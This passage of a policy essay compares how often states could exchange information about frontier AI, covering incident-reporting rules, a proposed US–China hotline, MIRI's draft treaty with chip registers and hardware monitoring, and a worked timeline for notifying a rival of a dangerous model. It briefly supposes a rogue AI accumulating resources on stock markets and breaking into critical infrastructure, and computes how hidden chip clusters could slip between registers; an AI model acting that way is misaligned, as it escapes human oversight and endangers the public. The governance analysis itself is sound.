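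Governments can also reuse reports that companies already file. CISA counted more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Its draft rule would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it gives another agency similar information in a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones. Until the rule is in force, nobody can tell how much duplication this removes. For AI, a government could build its declaration partly from what developers already send to EU or Californian authorities, if the law allowed the receiving office to pass it on.

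### Too many alerts

A reader who receives many trivial alerts may stop looking at any of them. Suppose an official receives five notices a year, two of them serious. Investigating a notice takes one unit of effort, and overlooking a serious one does as much harm as ten units of wasted effort, so a notice is worth investigating if the chance that it is serious is above 10%. Here the chance is 40%, and the official investigates them all. Now suppose negotiators widen the trigger for reporting, and 50 notices arrive, three of them serious. The chance falls to 6%. If all the notices look alike, the sensible course is to ignore them, and the official misses all three serious incidents, even though one more serious notice arrived than before.

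Companies and lawyers feared that a broad definition under CIRCIA would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). At 25,000 reports a year, CISA would receive about 100 every working day. A definition can also direct effort at the wrong things. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) argued that the compute threshold in the quarterly AI rule might miss strong models while burdening open-source projects, leaving officials to read about less important models.

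The proposed remedy is to sort notices by severity. In the example, if senders marked ten of the 50 notices as urgent and those ten included all three serious incidents, an urgent notice would have a 30% chance of being serious, and the official would investigate the urgent ones. The other 40 could wait for the next quarterly report. CIRCIA's version requires reports only of "substantial" incidents, such as a serious loss of confidential data or a major disruption of operations.

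There is little evidence so far that sorting reports by severity works, and CIRCIA's filter has not yet operated. The sender decides how severe an event is, so a government with something to hide has a reason to mark it as routine, and a company afraid of a fine may mark everything as urgent. Between rivals, marking a serious event as routine is the worse error. A short list of events that always count as urgent, like the list of four diseases in the health regulations, would make that harder to do.

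### What each report gives away

The industry groups worried about confidentiality as well as the hours reporting would take. CCIA objected to sending sensitive information by email and asked the bureau to state how it would store the data. Both groups wanted the reports exempted from US freedom of information requests. The bureau had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the law the rule was based on.

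Such safeguards keep a company's plans from the public and from competitors, but not from a rival government that receives the report. If states exchanged quarterly lists of training runs planned for the next six months, Beijing would learn what American companies intended to build before they had started, and Washington would learn the same about Chinese companies. A yearly return filed after the fact would also reveal the runs, but by then much of the advantage would be gone. That delay is part of what makes yearly declarations tolerable when they cover commercial secrets.

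Governments could hide individual companies' activity by exchanging only totals, but this protection weakens as reports become more frequent. Suppose five developers start ten large training runs a year between them, at random times. A yearly total of ten reveals little about any one company. In a monthly series, about 64% of the months with any run would have exactly one, and a reader who knew from the news or from hiring which company was preparing a model could often tell whose run it was. In a quarterly series, the share would be about 22%. States that want both frequent reports and secrecy would have to give less detail each time, such as a range instead of a count.

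A trusted intermediary could hold the details and pass on only a summary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses cloud providers in a related role, since the 2023 executive order also required companies that host large clusters to report. The paper treats the order as proof that such reporting is feasible, but concedes that nobody has tested its accuracy when a customer tries to evade it. The feasibility claim is generous, because the order lasted 15 months and its quarterly reporting rule never took effect. A cloud provider can see how much computation a customer uses, but may not know what the resulting model can do. It also cannot report on a developer that trains in its own data centres.

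An intermediary between states would need the trust of both sides. It would have to read and compare their confidential reports, which is more than governments allow the support unit in Geneva to do with the biological weapons returns.

### Late and mistaken reports

More frequent reporting also creates more chances for disputes over missed deadlines. A well-meaning state that files 95% of its reports on time has a 5% chance of missing a yearly deadline. Its chance of missing at least one deadline in a year rises to about 19% with quarterly reports and about 46% with monthly reports. Someone would have to follow up every miss, as the OSCE does. Ten equally reliable states filing monthly would miss an average of six deadlines a year, and because most of these misses would be innocent, a deliberate refusal would be harder to notice.

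Faster reporting also makes errors more likely, because a company that must report within 24 or 72 hours often does not yet know what happened. CIRCIA addresses this by requiring a supplementary report when the company learns something substantially new. The Commerce Department's draft similarly included 14-day and seven-day rounds of correction. Both treat the first report as provisional, which suits a regulator that can simply ask again.

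A rival government may read a correction as proof that the first message was a lie. Agreed wording could reduce this risk by limiting the first notice to the time, the type of event, whether it was still under way, and a date by which a fuller account would follow. The sender would then have less to retract, but also another deadline to meet.

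## Proposals for faster exchange between states on AI

Early work on confidence-building measures for AI dealt mainly with what states could share and much less with how often. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. Those rules applied all the time, and the two sides met once a year to review them. The 2023 workshop that Shoker and colleagues recorded also focused on the content of each measure. *International treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning training above a set amount of computation, with new communication channels and tested emergency plans.

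Later proposals address speed more directly. Some would have officials meet more often, some would require a warning when something happens, and a few would monitor computing hardware continuously.

### Meeting every quarter

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, has published a plan for a permanent Strategic AI Dialogue between Washington and Beijing. He drafted it with OpenAI's model Astra and doubts that the politics will allow it. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the current talks between the two governments, would also lead the dialogue. Delegations would meet for two days four times a year, preferably in Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. Bessent and He would attend at least two of the four meetings and review the conclusions of all of them.

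The plan assumes that some AI risks would harm both countries no matter which caused them, and that neither country can fully protect itself alone. Its agenda therefore covers subjects such as nuclear command, engineered diseases and incident notification, and leaves out most of the technological rivalry. Bishop wants China's security ministries and armed forces to take part, because civilian regulators could not discuss some of the gravest risks.

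Quarterly meetings would help most if each side brought new figures every time. If the quantity being reported doubled every four months, it would be 1.7 times the last reported figure just before the next meeting, compared with eight times under the annual Vienna calendar. But Bishop proposes talks rather than an exchange of forms, so officials could attend every meeting without disclosing anything.

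A series of meetings is easy to interrupt. The United States and China held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry described a meeting within the trade talks as a first dialogue on AI. If the two governments had agreed to exchange forms on fixed dates, any missed exchange would at least have been visible.

The two governments may also want to exchange information at different speeds. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that leading American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Beijing would learn much more from a description of an unreleased American model, which its own companies could not yet build, than from a description that was seven months old. Washington therefore has a reason to prefer delay. Quarterly talks might be more productive on another item in Bishop's plan,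 shared terms and measurement methods, because any other exchange would need these and they give away few secrets.

### Sending a notice when something happens

In a 2024 Lawfare article quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Christian Ruhl argued that measures tied to current AI capabilities would be relevant for only a few months. He recommended a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline stays useful as AI advances because it does not depend on a list of what models can do.

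Ruhl took two Cold War agreements as his models. The 1963 hotline agreement gave American and Soviet leaders a direct link after the Cuban missile crisis, during which Soviet diplomats in Washington had sent messages home by handing them to a telegraph courier. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. Each side must also give notice if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or interference that could create such a risk, and announce certain missile launches in advance.

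Two features of the 1971 text would be useful for AI. The duty covers unexplained incidents, so a state does not have to wait until it understands the cause. It also covers what a state's own warning systems pick up, so a state must report a problem it detects even if it did not cause it. The public description of the new US–China channel, by contrast, mentions only warnings about the sender's own models. That description leaves out one of Ruhl's examples, in which Beijing is the first to discover that a third country's laboratory has trained an AI that is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

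A hotline can fail because nobody answers, as happened over the Chinese balloon in 2023, and Ruhl warns that setting one up achieves little unless both sides use it. AI incidents can also be harder to notice than nuclear accidents, which the responsible government is unlikely to miss. An AI agent's break-in can look like ordinary hacking, and the agent's developer may not know about it for weeks.

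*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a possible path to a much stricter treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. In the second stage of the path, the United States and China exchange confidential disclosures once a year on their high-consequence AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centres. They do not share model weights or algorithms. Each side also notifies the other before any major training run or deployment above an agreed threshold.

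This proposal is the closest to the Vienna Document's combination of a yearly statement and advance notice of large exercises. Scher and colleagues present it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and do not say how far in advance a notice would be due. The timing matters because a training run can be short. On their assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A notice sent with the next monthly report could arrive after the run had ended.

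### Monitoring the hardware all the time

The stricter treaty comes closer to continuous reporting. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, so it is much more than a confidence-building measure. But states could adopt its reporting rules without the ban.

The rules would cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would move such groups into declared facilities and send a central technical body a register of the chips, with their locations, types and serial numbers where available. The first register would be due within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, with updates due at least every 90 days. A state would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to them.

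Inspectors would need that access because a register every 90 days leaves long gaps. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If larger groups worked equally efficiently, the time would be

days to reach 10^24 FLOP ≈ 11,700 / number of H100s

A hidden group of 130 chips could therefore complete a banned run between two registers, and 300 chips could do it in 39 days. These times would be longer in practice because larger groups lose some efficiency. The drafters think intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100.

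Even a perfect chip register would show only where the chips were. To check how they were being used, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and an inspector could repeat parts of the run to see whether they produced the same snapshots. Other researchers have proposed hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a small processor sealed into the same casing as the AI chip would check the chip's work against agreed rules.

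Neither method is ready for use between rivals. Scher and colleagues relied on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be available within months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they assumed development would still take two to five years. They added one to two years for fitting the mechanisms to existing chips, if governments were already tracking those chips. Counting from late 2025, the mechanisms would on their estimate be in place between late 2028 and late 2032. Aarne and colleagues thought that waiting instead for new chips with the mechanism built in might take four years.

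The two countries' chip industries are also becoming more separate. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built its own supply, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A monitoring device designed for American chips would miss a growing share of China's computing, and Beijing would have to trust a device its rival had designed. Some proposed versions would also let each government shut down the other's chips remotely. That would make the agreement easier to enforce, but either government could use the shutdown in an unrelated crisis.

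Even if the technology worked perfectly, chips could be used to measure how much computation a run used and perhaps identify what type of run it was, but states would still have to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Hardware monitoring would therefore be a good way to check notices about training runs but not notices about dangerous abilities.

Scher and colleagues also include a cheaper measure, taken from arms control treaties, that requires no new devices. Each state would promise not to interfere with the others' satellites and other remote sensing, or hide its activities from them. It would work best for the largest data centres, which are hard to conceal anyway because of their size and power use.

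### Who may change the definitions

All these arrangements depend on definitions that will go out of date, such as a compute threshold or a list of dangerous abilities. Two closely related draft texts differ on who may change these definitions. Scher and colleagues first released one in November 2025, later revised it, and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The table calls the first the MIRI draft and the second the book's treaty.

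| Question | MIRI draft | Book's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Who can change a definition or threshold? | The technical body, subject to a veto by either council member | The agency's technical staff, with a majority vote of the council |
| What happens in an emergency? | The director-general can make changes at once for 30 days, after which the council must approve them by consensus | The same for 30 days, after which the council decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours |
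| Who can amend the main text? | The council, by consensus | All parties, with none voting against; or the council recommends a change and no party rejects it within 90 days |
| Who sees reports on training runs? | The technical body, which shares them with the United States and China | The agency, which keeps them to itself unless it finds a violation |

Both drafts contain a nearly identical emergency clause, which is the fastest way to revise a category in any text discussed so far. It would let the head of the technical staff lower a compute threshold the same day if waiting would create a security risk. By comparison, the Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure took almost 20 months to list the Novichok agents.

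The texts differ most in who can keep or end the change after 30 days. Under *Article III* of the book's treaty, a majority of the council members present and voting can keep it. The quorum is two thirds of the 15 seats, so if ten members attended and all voted, six could settle a threshold for every party. No state has a veto, so the United States and China could both be outvoted. In the MIRI draft, either country can end the change by withholding its approval. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps this unanimity rule.

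Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the agreement against pressure to relax its limits. That is true of its permanent thresholds, which no single government can raise. But an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the council acts, so one government can restore the looser limit by withholding its agreement. Routine changes seem to stand until a council member vetoes them, but the draft sets no deadline for a veto, so a new definition could remain in doubt for months.

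Changing the main text is harder under the book's treaty. Under its *Article XIV*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment. The shorter route, in which silence for 90 days counts as approval, resembles the procedure for adding chemicals under the chemical weapons treaty. But if a party objects to a chemical, the conference of all parties can still add it, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The book's treaty provides for no vote after an objection, so a single objection would block a change made this way.

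Both drafts schedule a review conference every three years. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the same performance would need about a twenty-third as much computation by the first conference. Both drafts try to slow this trend by restricting research on more efficient methods, but Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

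The last row of the table matters most for a confidence-building measure. Under the book's treaty, states would report training runs before they began, but other governments would see the reports only if the agency found a violation, so they would be reassured only if they trusted the agency. Under the MIRI draft, both great powers would receive everything the technical body collects, and other states would have to rely on those two.

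Under the book's *Article IV*, a planned training run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. This protects states from delays by the agency, but it can extend the period any number of times, subject to appeal.

Finke instead considers how an agreement limiting AI should end. He proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would need the parties' agreement. If the parties could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest large data centre on record took to build.

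Unlike the Vienna Document, Finke's agreement could lapse if a government refused to negotiate. That risk puts pressure on everyone who values the agreement, but the government that values it least has the most bargaining power. If an agreement to exchange AI reports had a fixed term, a rival that wanted to stop reporting would only have to wait for the term to end.

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have examined another model, a framework convention on AI. States would first agree on general aims and institutions, then add detailed rules in separate protocols. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed states to research without requiring emissions cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. States could adopt a framework while still disagreeing on what to report. However, a new protocol normally binds only the states that join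 it, so each new reporting category could require another round of ratification unless the original convention allowed a quicker procedure. Finke would include restrictions from the start because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

### Whether governments would accept these rules

A basic objection to all such clauses is that states will not let others change what they have promised. Finke makes a version of it against councils of experts. A government might weigh job losses against the risk of catastrophe differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious than they are. If the experts' verdict were binding, the government would see it as a limit on its sovereignty and might refuse to join. In his proposal, the new organisation therefore proposes conditions and the parties decide whether to accept them.

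This objection is strongest against the book's treaty, at least in Washington and Beijing. The MIRI draft answers it for those two governments by giving each a veto, but it also lets them amend the main text for every other party. The other parties may suggest amendments, which the council can ignore. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council keeps the agreement responsive, and they expect that it might expand. Each new member would also have a veto.

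The strength of the objection depends on how much governments fear AI. Finke notes that states accepted IAEA inspections, an unprecedented intrusion, because they thought the danger of nuclear war was unacceptable. After a serious AI disaster, they might accept clauses they would reject today. The objection is also weaker for a reporting rule than for a ban, since a state outvoted on a definition would have to disclose more but could still build what it liked. However, it might have to disclose what it most wanted to hide.

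On 19 November 2026, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Stan (2026) had already reported in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the United States would press other G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies.

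Trump was more open to a bilateral arrangement. iDNES.cz's *Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI* reports that after meeting Xi, he called minimal safeguards positive. Asked what they would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China, in its account of the meeting, also promised more cooperation on AI.

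An agency that could outvote the United States therefore has no prospects for now. A bilateral notice system is more realistic, since the administration has already agreed to a channel for incidents. The main problem is deciding who would update the system's definitions. New START offers a precedent that would not require a new international body. Its joint commission of officials from both sides could agree on technical changes to the treaty's protocol without a formal amendment, so long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

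Because the commission has only two members, either government could block a new reporting requirement by objecting, even if changes took effect automatically unless someone objected. Such a rule would still have some value, because a distracted or divided government would consent by missing the deadline, and one that refused would have to do so by a known date.

### A model that passes a danger level in May

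A hypothetical case shows how a combined system could work. Suppose countries A and B have agreed to these rules by 2028:

- Each sends a baseline declaration every year, true as of 1 January and due by 31 January.
- Each sends a notice before any training run above a compute threshold.
- If a company finds that its model has reached a listed danger level, it tells its government within 72 hours. The government notifies the other side within a further 72 hours and sends a fuller account 14 days later.
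- On 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, each state takes stock and has until the 15th of the month to report events since its last return, or to state that there were none.
- A joint technical body can propose new definitions, which take effect after 60 days unless either state objects. In an emergency, its head can apply one at once for 30 days.

The deadlines in this example are assumptions, except for the emergency rule, which comes from the two drafts. One of the listed danger levels is reached when a model can take control of a simulated power network without human help. In March, a company in country A starts training a model that reaches this level.

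| Date | Event | Days after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2028 | A's baseline arrives; the model does not exist yet | |
| 20 February | A gives notice of a large training run starting on 1 March | |
| 15 April | A's return reports one run in progress and no danger level reached | |
| 10 May | The company's test shows that the model has reached the level | 0 |
| 13 May | Deadline for the company to tell A's government | 3 |
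| 16 May | Deadline for A to notify B | 6 |
| 30 May | Fuller account due, with the test, its version and the safeguards | 20 |
| 15 July | A's next return repeats the event | 66 |
| 31 January 2029 | The next baseline arrives | 266 |

With only the yearly baseline, B would have learned of the model 266 days after the test. Quarterly returns alone would have cut that to 66 days, and the event notice cuts it to six. B could then check the defences of its power network while the model was still new, possibly before anyone outside the company could use it. If B asked questions on 17 May, the MIRI draft's rule would require an acknowledgement within 36 hours and a clarification within five days, by 22 May. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar answer.

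Later reports serve as a check on earlier notices. If A sent no notice in May, it would have to report the model in its July return or falsely state that nothing had happened. B would also know from the February notice that a large run had begun in March, and could ask about the results.

The timetable depends on when the company tests the model. Suppose an unfinished version had the ability on 20 March, but nobody ran the test until 10 May. A's April return would be wrong, although A filed it in good faith. B would hear of the ability by 16 May, 57 days after it appeared, and might suspect deception. A would reduce that risk if its return said that no model had reached a listed level in the tests run by 1 April and named those tests, so that B could see what had not been tested. Requiring companies to test at set points during training would shorten the delay.

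The system also relies on A's government having a legal right to the company's results. No US federal law specifically gives Washington that right today, and without it the first deadline in the chain would be voluntary.

Now suppose the company finds on 10 May that the model can break a widely used method of encryption. No category covers this finding, so A does not have to notify B. The company publishes the finding on 1 June, and the technical body proposes a new category that day.

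Under the ordinary procedure, the category takes effect on 31 July if neither country objects. The company then has until 3 August to report to its government, and A has until 6 August to notify B, 88 days after the discovery. If the body's head declares an emergency, the category applies from 1 June and A's notice is due on 7 June, 28 days after the discovery. B would have read the company's publication by then, but an official notice could add which customers had access and whether the company had restricted the model.

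The 30-day emergency period is too short for this procedure. It ends on 1 July, but the ordinary change cannot take effect until 31 July. Any similar model discovered in between would fall outside the rules until then. A 60-day emergency period would close the gap.

A might also object, since its own company built the model. Its objection would stop the ordinary change, and the emergency rule would lapse on 1 July. Expecting this, A's officials might delay the notice due on 7 June until the duty had expired. The agreement could discourage that by keeping the duty in force for anything discovered before the rule lapsed. B could not compel A to accept the category, but it would have A's dated, written refusal and would know which ability it concerned.

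If nobody objects, the October return covers the new category for the first time. A's officials must ask every declared developer whether any of its models fall within the category, including models finished before it existed, and send B the answer by 15 October.
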